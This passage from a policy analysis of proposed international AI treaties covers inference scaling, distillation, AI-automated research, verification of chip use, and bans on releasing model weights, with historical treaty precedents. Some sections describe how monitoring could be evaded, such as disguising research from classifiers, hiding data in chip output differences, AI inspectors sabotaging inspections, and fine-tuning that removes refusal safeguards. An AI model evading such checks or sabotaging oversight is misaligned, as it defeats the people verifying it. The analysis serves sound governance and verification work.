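A model can also do better by working for longer, for example by writing a chain of reasoning ten times as long, or by attempting a problem a hundred times and keeping the best attempt. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* (2025) warns that rapid growth in inference compute, the compute used to run a model, could undermine rules based on training compute. *The Inference Gap* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the EU AI Act and companies' own safety policies, arguing that developers could train a model below a threshold and then reach frontier-level capability by using more compute for inference.

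To test this idea, Ruiloba Portilla sorted public benchmark results by the model's training compute and the number of tokens it had produced, then averaged the ten best scores within each range of token counts. The four main benchmarks covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics, very hard exam questions and reasoning over long documents.

On the science test, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70 per cent, while models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two counts differ by a factor of only about 14. Either figure fits an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires ten to a hundred times as much inference compute.

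This is a poor bargain for a company with millions of customers, but a very good one for somebody with a few valuable problems. For a model of M's size, 1.5 million extra tokens take about

2 × 10^11 × 1.5×10^6 = 3×10^17 FLOP.

Training with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25 uses 9×10^24 fewer, so a developer could generate the extra tokens about 30 million times before using up the difference. Smaller models also need less compute for each token, which raises that number further.

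However, in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better for any given number. The data show that extra inference has an effect closer to that of a tenfold increase in training compute. This is less than Ord feared, which was that inference might lift a 10^24 FLOP model to the level of one trained with 10^27.

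OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI released them on the same day, and they fall on either side of the MIRI draft's cap. The smaller model took about 5.5×10^23 FLOP to train, and the larger, which matches M, took about nine times as much. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. It gained about five times as much as the smaller model from each increase in tokens on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of using tools to serve customers. The larger model's advantage from extra tokens was generally greatest on the harder tests.

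These results are reassuring about new models below the cap, but less so about M. If large models benefit most from extra computation on hard problems, the grandfathered models would gain the most. The number of tokens that models can use before their scores level off has also risen on most of the benchmarks.

The evidence is also thin. The comparison of the gpt-oss models rests on only two settings for each. Elsewhere, the levelling off comes from comparing different models rather than running the same model for longer, and scores already near 100 per cent have little room to rise. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the benchmarks lean towards science and mathematics, that the training compute figures for most companies are estimates, and that the analysis does not cover making repeated attempts and keeping the best. That method might work particularly well where a computer can check the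 answer.

No article of the MIRI draft limits how much inference an owner may use on a task. Article VII lets the technical body restrict the speed of monitored chips, but mainly so that inspectors can distinguish inference from training. Scher and colleagues saw early signs that inference was becoming more important, but thought their agreement would probably still be enough if states adopted it soon. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that a dangerous amount of inference might require so many chips that only monitored data centres could supply it. That is plausible for running thousands of copies of M at once, but not for a single user working on a very hard question.

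### Training a new model on the old one's answers

In distillation, the student model learns from M's finished answers and often from its reasoning. These outputs are much more informative than ordinary text, because M can clearly explain exactly the kind of problem the student needs to learn to solve.

DeepSeek measured the effect in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) by training several smaller published models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of them, with 32 billion weights, then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The same original model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek gave it extensive reinforcement learning instead. R1 scored about 80 per cent. The competition had only 30 problems, and mathematics suits this method, but the smaller model clearly acquired most of R1's skill at this kind of problem. Training on so few examples takes far less than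 10^23 FLOP.

The student in that experiment was an existing model, so the MIRI draft would treat the work as post-training. A student starting from random weights would probably be subject to the cap instead. It would have to learn everything else within that cap, from grammar to chemistry, so it would be unlikely to match M in every area.

A student that simply copies its teacher is unlikely to surpass it. But an owner could let M work on each problem for a long time, keep only the answers that pass a check, and train a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly. The new model could repeat the process. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification and considers it a possible form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, improved in a similar way. Most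 useful work has no check as reliable as the rules of Go, which determine who has won.

Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether companies run this loop, but found that conditions increasingly favour it. The cost of running one widely used set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, which also lowers the cost of producing training examples in bulk. The estimate is very sensitive to method, and leaving out one outlying performance level reduces an alternative average to 27.

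The MIRI draft sets no limit on learning from older models. However, developers must give inspectors all the training data for a run above 10^22 FLOP, so a large collection of M's answers would be hard to conceal in such a run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that a treaty could restrict the amount of AI-generated data, the subjects it covers or the models that may produce it. Such rules would need a reliable way to prove which data a developer had used, and existing methods are not ready.

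### How much has distillation helped Chinese developers?

The United States and China, the two countries that the MIRI draft depends on, are already in a serious dispute over distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, and American officials have made similar accusations. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

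The accusers and the Chinese developers disagree about how much difference distillation made. The accusers have a reason to attribute Chinese success to copying, while the developers have a reason to credit their own engineers. DeepSeek's experiment shows that distillation can transfer a great deal of skill, but the teacher in that experiment was DeepSeek's own model, R1.

If distillation was the main cause, selling online access to M would spread its abilities even if the owner kept the weights secure, and a grandfathering clause would need rules about who could buy answers in bulk. If it was a minor cause, the student's own training would matter more, and the cap would hold the student back. But distillation may do less under the MIRI draft than the recent record suggests, because Chinese developers have been free to train their models with more than 10^24 FLOP.

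### When the old model does AI research

So far, M has only become better at its customers' work. The problem for the treaty would be much bigger if that work included AI research. A better training method benefits every later model, and M could help find one through inference alone.

The MIRI draft permits inference because its drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models could not do much of the work of AI development. They accepted that a model able to automate much of that work would overturn this judgement, because more efficient algorithms could make up for the restrictions on chips. In a talk that month, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said that verifying a research ban would become "a much harder problem" once AIs did most of the research.

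AI has moved quickly towards that point. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. Anthropic's recent promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones makes sense only if such use has become normal practice. Chief scientists and founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Companies have a commercial interest in making such claims, but advertising is an unlikely motive for asking the government to help slow development down.

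AI systems that write most of the code are not necessarily doing most of the research, because somebody still has to choose the question, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and decide what to try next. In the June 2026 paper on verification, Scher wrote that people were still important to the research, but expected this to change substantially within several years. By the time a treaty took effect, AI systems would probably do a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it.

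Even so, the August 2025 assumption no longer looks safe. Models that write most of a laboratory's code surely contribute a lot to its progress, even if they cannot run the laboratory. A treaty that began in 2027 would grandfather these models and would need some control over inference from the start.

Supporters of the MIRI draft can reply that other clauses already cover much of this. The research ban applies equally to people who do the research themselves and people who use M to do it. Article VIII also forbids parties to help with prohibited research by providing "controlled tools or chips", which might cover an owner who knowingly let customers use M for it. Ideas from M would also still need testing. Scher notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and that the effect of some of the most important ideas depends on scale. Large experiments need monitored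 chips, where inspectors would reject any method that was not on the whitelist, so a secret project could discover a better algorithm and have nowhere to use it at full scale.

But the early part of the work is much easier to hide. Scher cites an estimate by Barnett that about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. That is a tenth of the amount a developer would have to report under the MIRI draft. The research would still be illegal, and Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. That guess is about human effort, though, and if M could do most of the work, a few people willing to break the law could replace a large team.

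Better algorithms would also reduce the compute needed to train a model like M. A run of 10^22 FLOP, the largest that does not have to be reported, is 500 times too small to do so today. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a run of that size would be enough in about 5.7 years, or in 2.7 years if AI researchers raised the rate to tenfold. Inspections of large runs would therefore delay unreported training of such a model, but the length of the delay would depend on how well governments enforced the research ban.

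### Could inspectors recognise forbidden research?

Inspectors have a fairly good chance of telling training from inference. MIRI summarises a 2026 paper by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, who built a classifier that detects training from a chip's memory use, power consumption and similar signs, without reading the data. They also describe how to build classifiers that detect disguised training.

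Checking that an owner has honestly declared its inference is harder but looks possible. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes recording the traffic on a data centre's network and repeating some of the declared work. The owner and the inspectors would each supply computers they trusted and compare the results. Chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, which leaves room to hide information in the differences. But another paper in the MIRI summary shows that inspectors can reproduce the outputs exactly, even on different hardware, if they have full details of the original set-up.

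These methods could prove that M answered the questions its owner declared, but they would not show whether those questions were part of forbidden research. A person or a program would have to read them to determine that. Scher suggests running automatic classifiers on everything users ask, everything the model writes and every tool it uses. Many AI companies already do this to detect other misuse, and Scher thinks extending it to AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covered all inference would be much harder, and users might fool the classifier by disguising their work.

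Harmless requests would also far outnumber forbidden ones. Suppose that M's owner handles 100 million requests a day and that 1,000 of them are for forbidden research. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest would produce 950 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. These figures are invented, and generous. Inspectors could look for patterns across many requests, since a research project lasts for weeks, but this would mean keeping records of what individual customers did.

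The false alarms would also tend to involve work that the MIRI draft encourages, such as research on AI for particular uses. A hospital could lawfully ask M to help it train a model that reads scans, and much of the code would look the same as code for a more capable general model. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need to know what the customer was trying to build, and the customer might not know yet whether a method would work more widely.

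Scher's alternative is to let chips run only approved models. Developers might get a model approved by removing its knowledge of AI research, training it to refuse such work or showing that it failed at such work in tests. None of these methods is reliable yet, and no test can currently establish the most a model can do. M is especially difficult because removing an ability from a finished model is itself post-training and might exceed the limit. The scheme would also need proof of which model each chip was running. The nearest precedent, the software locks that film and music companies use to prevent copying, has a poor record.

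Inspectors would probably rely on AI systems for much of the reading, since people could not keep up and customers would object to human readers. Scher points out that these systems would have to resist manipulation and not sabotage the inspection themselves. But watching an AI system closely raises fewer legal objections than watching a human researcher, so governments could agree to more intrusive checks.

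If inspectors could not get enough assurance, Article VII would require the owner to switch off the chips. The drafters were mainly thinking of hidden training, but the article covers prohibited activities in general. If the technical body applied it to research, M's owner could keep running M on a large scale only while the checks on M's work were good enough. Grandfathering would then be much less secure than it looks, and a cautious technical body could end it without amending the treaty.

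None of this would apply to copies of M on unmonitored chips. Barnett expects that controlling models able to automate AI research would require inspecting even small clusters, which might be prohibitively difficult. The weights of the largest published models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of the 16 H100s that anyone may keep. Scher and colleagues mention that the limit might have to fall to eight chips. Eight chips could not hold the largest of these models in their ordinary form, but they would still have more than three times the memory that M's weights need.

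## Can a treaty keep the weights of powerful models from being released?

A government can order M switched off only while it knows who has the weights. If the owner publishes them, anyone can download the 200-gigabyte file in about four and a half hours over an ordinary 100-megabit connection and run M on hardware that no inspector knows about. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that publishing the weights removes almost every technical control. The owner cannot revoke a download, limit how much someone uses the model or restore safeguards that someone has removed.

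Thousands of versions of advanced models with every safeguard deliberately removed are already on Hugging Face, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.

A treaty body can therefore do almost nothing if it wrongly allows M's owner to publish the weights, whereas it can lift a mistaken ban a year later. This is a good reason for caution in doubtful cases, though researchers and small companies would have to do without M while they waited.

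Publishing weights also weakens other parts of a treaty. Under the MIRI draft, a country that leaves must help the remaining members certify that it can no longer deploy systems above the thresholds. If M's weights are on the internet, that certification depends entirely on the country's lack of chips.

### Which proposals ban release?

The most explicit proposal comes from a think tank's policy paper, not a draft treaty. *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, published by the Centre for Future Generations before the May 2024 summit in Seoul, urged governments to prohibit the open-sourcing of models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. Training such a model takes a lot of money and expertise, but misusing it after publication can cost little. The think tank expected the ban to spare most research because most open models that researchers use are smaller.

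Governments would lower its threshold as training methods improved and raise it once models above it had proved safe. These adjustments can cancel out. If models trained with 3×10^25 FLOP proved safe to publish, but training methods had meanwhile become three times as efficient, the threshold would stay at 10^25 FLOP.

This ban would have stopped Meta from publishing the weights of its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024, because the model took almost 4×10^25 FLOP to train. It would not have affected DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B or M, which are all below the threshold.

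The Miotti draft goes much further. It bans the transfer and possession of models above 10^24 FLOP, which makes it illegal to publish them or do nearly anything else with them. It also makes publication difficult below that level, because anyone who develops *or uses* a model between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards. If a company published a model trained with 5×10^23 FLOP, every person who ran it would have to meet this requirement.

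Other proposals restrict release less directly. PauseAI wants an agency to approve models before deployment, and deployment would presumably include putting the weights online. *A Narrow Path* would allow deployment only after a developer had made a valid safety case, which is hard to do for a model that strangers can alter. The caps in the TAISC draft, as Scholefield and colleagues describe them, apply to development, so they would not obviously stop an owner from publishing an old model. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty*, which makes a similar set of proposals, includes "Safe APIs". An API lets customers use a model over the internet while the owner keeps the weights, so people would have less need of a published copy.

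The MIRI draft does not ban releasing weights, so M's owner could post M's weights the day after the agreement began without breaking any of its fifteen articles. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the limits on retraining and on unmonitored chips, which apply to anyone who downloads M. These limits address their main worry, that somebody will build superintelligence, but do much less to stop a person from using M unmodified to attack a hospital's computers.

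Article VIII of the draft forbids parties from sharing prohibited research by publishing or teaching it, so M's owner might be free to release the model but not a paper explaining how to train a better one. The technical body could perhaps argue that the weights are a "controlled tool" for such research, but the drafters should not leave such an important question to interpretation.

Scher and colleagues see release as a problem. They suggest, among other steps, that the United States work with China now on standards for open weights, particularly for models that might help someone make biological weapons. Controls on proliferation might also have to be in place before the halt ends, and these would be hard to achieve if owners had published their models during the halt.

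### What counts as release?

A ban has to distinguish publication from several other ways in which people outside the company might get M's weights or its abilities.

| Event | Who has the weights afterwards | What a treaty could require |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone | Permission in advance |
| Private transfer | A known recipient | Approval, and the same security duties for the recipient |
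| Theft | The thief, and perhaps anyone | Strong security, immediate reporting and a ban on hosting stolen copies |
| Paid access | Only the owner | Checks on customers and on bulk collection of answers |

An American rule shows what can happen if drafters treat these separately without comparing the results. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of certain closed models, but, as the essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, it excluded models whose weights were public. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to give them to the whole world. The exclusion made some sense, because a government can hardly control the export of something that is already online. A treaty that copied it, however, would reward owners for publishing. (The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.)

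Some cases fall between publication and private transfer. An owner might give M to 5,000 researchers who have each signed a promise not to share it. One of them would probably leak it, so a treaty might limit the number of recipients or let them study M only on the owner's computers. A transfer to a public safety institute is much less risky, and a treaty should allow it.

A ban on publishing a model's weights cannot prevent theft, and an owner who wanted the weights public could guard them badly and blame a thief. Penalties for poor security would discourage this. An owner who sells access to the model keeps control of the weights, although customers might still train other models on its answers (distillation).

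Drafters could easily overlook updates to models that are already public. A company could publish a small file of changes that makes such a model much better. The file is useless by itself, so whether the treaty allows its release should depend on the resulting model.

### What is already public?

Many capable models would already be in circulation before any ban began. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. Five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Some of the ten had about 400 times as many weights as others, so "open models" is a very loose category.

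In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. Its training compute can't be inferred from its size, because it uses only about 32 billion weights for each token. Inspectors applying a compute threshold to a published model may have to rely on the developer's word or an outside estimate.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was the company's first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and OpenAI reported that it nearly matched its closed model o4-mini on reasoning tests. In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba had mostly chosen to publish their models' weights by 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The essay *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, which is critical of Anthropic's proposals for regulation, cites the open model GLM 5.2 as a sign of the competition facing companies that keep their models closed. Open models give companies with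 small budgets useful tools at a fraction of the cost.

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. *Beyond the binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind. A more recent report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open software, found that the average performance gap had narrowed sharply within a year. The best open models, most of them Chinese, are still some months behind the best closed ones. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* cites the Mozilla report's findings that 79 per cent of developers build with open models, and that these models account for about a third of the work but only 4 per cent of the revenue.

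### A threshold in compute or in capability?

The Centre for Future Generations no longer relies on a single compute threshold. *Beyond the binary*, also published as a research paper in February 2026, proposes that developers release models in tiers, with more openness for models they have shown to be safer.

One of its examples shows the weakness of the earlier threshold. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure what Anthropic's unpublished tests did, so the comparison does not prove that R1 was as dangerous. But training the original R1 took only about 4×10^24 FLOP. Unless the update more than doubled that, a ban starting at 10^25 FLOP would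 have let DeepSeek publish the updated model without any tests.

The problem grows as small models catch up with older large ones. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model trained with about 1.1×10^24 FLOP in 2026 could match one that took 10^25 in 2024. A fixed threshold between the two would forbid publishing the older model but allow publishing the newer one. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research should slow this trend, but they would not undo progress already made.

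If a treaty bars ordinary developers from training above 10^24 FLOP, a release ban that starts at 10^25 FLOP applies only to models that predate the cap and to new ones from a joint laboratory or another exempt developer. To restrict the release of new models from ordinary developers, drafters would need either a release threshold below the cap or a capability test.

Support is growing for testing models' capabilities. A recent evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, described by Mishcon de Reya, suggests that governments should consider how close a model's dangerous capabilities are to the frontier, as well as whether its weights are open. Anthropic has proposed switching from a compute threshold to a capability test as training gets cheaper, according to *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*. The US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)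 concluded in 2024 that closed models are good indicators of what open ones will later be able to do. Testing the leading closed models could therefore give a treaty body some warning before an open developer asked to publish a model with similar capabilities.

A test on the day of release can still be badly wrong, because people may find new abilities in a published model years later. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control* gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights. When Meta published it in July 2024, nobody could cheaply turn it into a reasoning model. Seven months later, researchers released a set of 1,000 worked examples that made this possible. Even if each example were 10,000 tokens long, one pass through them would take

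6 × 4.05×10^11 × 10^7 ≈ 2.4×10^19 FLOP,

about a four-hundredth of the amount that a developer would have to report under the MIRI draft. Testers can try the best known methods of improving a model before its release, but they cannot try methods that nobody has invented. The treaty body would have to refuse some models that passed its tests only narrowly.

Developers of open models have a different complaint. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that existing rules exempt open models up to a certain level, above which developers face uncertain liability and have no clear way to comply. Closed developers find compliance easier because they control how people use their models. A treaty could reduce this uncertainty by giving developers a binding decision before they publish a model. Compute could determine which owners have to apply for permission,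 and tests of a copy with its safeguards removed could determine whether they get it.

### Do safeguards survive modification?

A treaty could allow the release of quite capable models if their safeguards lasted, but most do not. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, and further training can reverse this, even by accident. *Beyond the binary* cites a study in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

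Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion weights. Removing the text did not make the models noticeably worse at other subjects, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of further training. They could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt.

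That result is encouraging but limited. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2×10^19 FLOP, and the MIRI draft would let anyone use 800 times as much without telling an inspector. The method also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, but a model that is very good at finding and fixing software faults will probably also be good at exploiting them. The AI company Thinking Machines supports open release, but its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* still treats separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence as a research question.

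Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120B, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, deliberately tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The modified model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company did not consider highly dangerous in either field. OpenAI could therefore publish gpt-oss-120B without assuming that its safeguards would stay in place. The same test would be sensible for a treaty, but fewer models will pass it as they become more capable.

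### The case for open release

Independent research is probably the best reason to publish weights. Outsiders who can only query a model over the internet cannot examine its internals, retrain it or be sure the owner has not changed it since their last experiment. Thinking Machines calls safe open models public goods because they let many people do safety work and inspect the choices developers made in training.

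This argument is stronger under a treaty, because most of the alignment research that might end the ban would have to use existing models. If only their owners could study the best ones, progress would depend on a few companies, which might not want to publish embarrassing results.

As a compromise, *Position* (2025) proposes requiring companies to publish a small "analog" of each frontier model, distilled from it and trained with the same data and objectives, so that outsiders could study the analog and help make the original safer. Some findings would surely carry over. But if the worst alignment problems appear only in very capable models, as Scher and colleagues expect, the analog might not have them. A good analog would also spread some of the original's abilities. Supervised access to the original's weights on secure computers would be better for this research, provided that somebody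 other than the owner chose the researchers.

Countries will find it harder to protect their autonomy if model weights are not published. The Centre for Future Generations warns in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that Europe could remain permanently dependent on foreign providers if it has no alternatives, though it also stresses that nobody can recall published weights. A government with its own copy of M can keep its hospitals and tax offices running if the owner raises prices or the owner's country cuts off access. Under a treaty, a government could not respond by paying a local company to train a better model.

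Sharing models privately could meet part of this need. The treaty might entitle each member to a copy of certain old models, which the member would keep in a monitored data centre. Owners would want compensation, and each extra copy would give thieves another target. Countries outside the treaty would get no copies, which some members might consider an advantage.

The third argument concerns dependence on a few firms. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power, and that society also needs the means to defend itself. Open models do help defenders such as a small hospital, which can use one to look for faults in its own software without sending patient records to another company. But attackers can use the same model, and they need only one fault that the hospital has missed. The imbalance is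 worse for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than downloading a model.

Governments may also restrict open models for reasons that have little to do with safety. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* says American officials have suggested they might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. The article opposes a ban but argues that open and closed developers should have the same duty to reduce risk. This is fair in principle, but a closed developer can meet the duty by monitoring its customers, while an open developer has to make the model safe before releasing it.

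### Old models under a release ban

A ban that covers only models trained after the cut-off date would leave two large gaps. First, copies of Kimi K2, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would remain in circulation, and governments could not collect them all under any treaty. They could order websites to stop hosting the models, which would inconvenience casual users but not anyone who already had a copy. Second, owners could still release old models they had kept private, including the strongest closed ones. A company losing money in 2030 might well release its best old model to attract attention, or sell it to somebody who would release it.

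Extending the ban to unpublished old models would close the second gap, but it would hurt companies that compete by publishing their models. Suppose one company has the best closed model on the cut-off date, and a rival was about to publish a slightly weaker one. The ban does not harm the leader, which never intended to publish, but the rival can no longer win users by giving its model away, and the cap prevents it from training a better one. For as long as the treaty lasts, the leader's customers also lose what might have been a free alternative.

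How much power a ban on releasing weights gives the leading developer depends on how good the published models already are. If they are nearly as good as the closed ones, customers can switch to them, so the ban gives the leader little extra power. It also prevents little harm in that case, because attackers can use the published models too. When the closed models are far ahead, a ban improves safety the most and also gives their owners the most power.

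Announcing such a ban in advance would probably prompt owners to publish their models before it took effect. Training a new model takes weeks or months, but an owner can upload a finished one in an afternoon. The parties would therefore have to freeze releases on the day they announced the ban, even if they needed another year to agree on the tests. They could then let owners apply to release existing models one at a time, starting with models no more capable than those already public.

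## How did similar exceptions in earlier treaties turn out?

Some past exceptions to bans on dangerous things reserved an activity for an approved body, as the TAISC draft would do with its joint laboratory. Others let states keep what they already had, as the MIRI draft would with existing models. A few of these exceptions have worked for decades. Others have caused lasting resentment, and a court found that one government had misused its exception.

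### An international monopoly on atomic research

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations' commission on atomic energy. It built on the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which has a chapter on telling "safe" atomic activities from "dangerous" ones. Under Baruch's plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage the dangerous activities, license the rest and control the world's uranium and thorium. Only the Authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives.

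Baruch gave two reasons for this monopoly in his speech, which is reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He argued that inspectors could not recognise secret bomb work unless their agency knew more about bombs than anyone else. Inspection would also be easier, because anyone else seen running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for.

Both reasons apply to AI. A joint laboratory could study training methods so that inspectors know what to look for, perhaps without building ever stronger models. Inspection would be easier with very few exemptions. If only one laboratory at a known site may train above the cap, any other large run is suspicious, whereas inspectors would have to look into each exemption if dozens of hospitals and car makers held them.

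The Baruch Plan failed largely over whether control or disarmament would come first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once a system of control was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported by telegram that Gromyko wanted to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. Baruch also wanted to stop the great powers from using their UN vetoes to protect violators.

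Neither side had much reason to trust the other. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Soviet Union was secretly developing its own bomb during the talks, using information its spies had taken from Los Alamos. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. States never adopted the plan, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) calls revolutionary, so nobody knows how the Authority would have behaved.

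The plan shows how an existing arsenal can obstruct a joint institution. The United States would have kept its bombs during the transition, while everyone else gave up the right to build any. A country with the best AI models might make a similar offer and also be refused. But the United States and China both have strong models today, whereas the Soviet Union had no bombs when it was negotiating.

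Baruch wanted to spread the Authority's plants around the world, and estimated that a country could build a bomb within a year of seizing one. Spreading a joint AI laboratory over several countries would also stop any one host country from controlling it, but would make it somewhat less secure.

### A tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets members make small amounts of the most dangerous agents for research, medicine and protection, for instance to test gas masks. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, says a state may have no more than one tonne of these chemicals at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. The state must make them at a single small-scale facility, except for some smaller quantities that may be made elsewhere.

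No reaction vessel at the facility may hold more than 100 litres, vessels above 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. The state has to describe a new facility in detail 180 days before it opens and declare each year what the facility made and plans to make. Inspectors visit and install monitoring instruments.

The one-tonne limit is useful because inspectors can check it without judging what the staff intend. A tonne of nerve agent still contains many millions of lethal doses, but it is too little for a government to fight a war with. Russia, by comparison, declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined.

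No declared facility is publicly known to have become a source of chemical weapons, and the known violations happened elsewhere. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared its stocks, but international investigators found that its forces used sarin in 2017. In 2018 somebody used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Members then added more nerve agents to the treaty's list, and the OPCW (2020), which runs the treaty, issued guidance applying the existing rules on facilities to them.

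A joint AI laboratory would be a much bigger exception than the chemical facility. The facility works far below the scale that the ban is mainly meant to prevent, whereas the TAISC draft's laboratory could use 250 times as much compute as anyone else. Every member state may also have its own facility, so the exception gives no country a lead. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a small research allowance for every member, with fixed limits on chips and training compute.

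Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of nerve agent a year for research or medicine do not have to declare it. The MIRI draft has a similar exemption for owners of 16 H100 chips or fewer. But a model, unlike nerve agent, can be copied, so someone with a single copy of M can make a thousand more.

### Two laboratories with smallpox

After the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicated smallpox, it tried to collect the remaining samples of the virus. According to the National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999), by the end of 1983 all known stocks were in two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow. Russia moved its stocks to a centre in Siberia in 1994. The arrangement is based on decisions by WHO's members and has no treaty of its own.

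In 1996, according to WHO, its members set June 1999 as the date for destroying the smallpox virus. When that date came, they allowed "temporary" retention for research, and both laboratories still have it in 2026. At the 2011 assembly, the United States and Russia wanted to wait five years before discussing a new date, while many other countries wanted prompt destruction. Medical Xpress' *WHO puts back decision on smallpox virus samples* (2011) reported that the members argued for two days and then postponed the question for three years. A vote for destruction might have changed little, since it would not have legally bound the United States or Russia, according to KUNC's *Has the time come to destroy smallpox for good* (2011).

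D. A. Henderson, who had led the eradication programme, said the reasons for keeping the virus had become obscure. But some of the research has been useful. American regulators approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in 2018. That year WHO's advisory committee mostly agreed that developing safer vaccines no longer required live virus, except in studies already approved. Its members were divided over diagnostic tests, and most thought drug research still needed the virus, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). By 2024 member states could point to benefits for treating mpox, a related disease, and WHO's *Progress reports* describe plans for more research.

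A joint AI laboratory could extend its life in much the same way. Its researchers would nearly always have another worthwhile experiment, and its host countries would have the most influence over when to stop. If members can postpone the closing date whenever research is still useful, they will probably keep postponing it.

The safeguards have worked better than the deadline. WHO must approve each project with live virus before it starts, and its teams inspect both sites every two years. The WHO team that visited Atlanta in April and May 2026 found nothing that needed immediate correction.

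However, inspectors can only visit the stocks they know about. In 2014, staff at another American facility found 16 forgotten vials. Six contained live smallpox virus, more than thirty years after the official number of laboratories holding the virus had fallen to two. Hidden copies of a model's weights would be even harder to find.

Controlling smallpox is also becoming a matter of controlling information. In 2015 a group of experts advised WHO that synthetic biology had increased the risk of the disease coming back, and other scientists later built horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA. WHO now bars every laboratory except the two repositories from holding more than 20 per cent of the smallpox virus's DNA. Making a live virus still takes a well-equipped laboratory and considerable skill, far more than running a downloaded model does. M would also have millions of customers, whereas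 hardly anyone outside research wants smallpox.

### Whales for science

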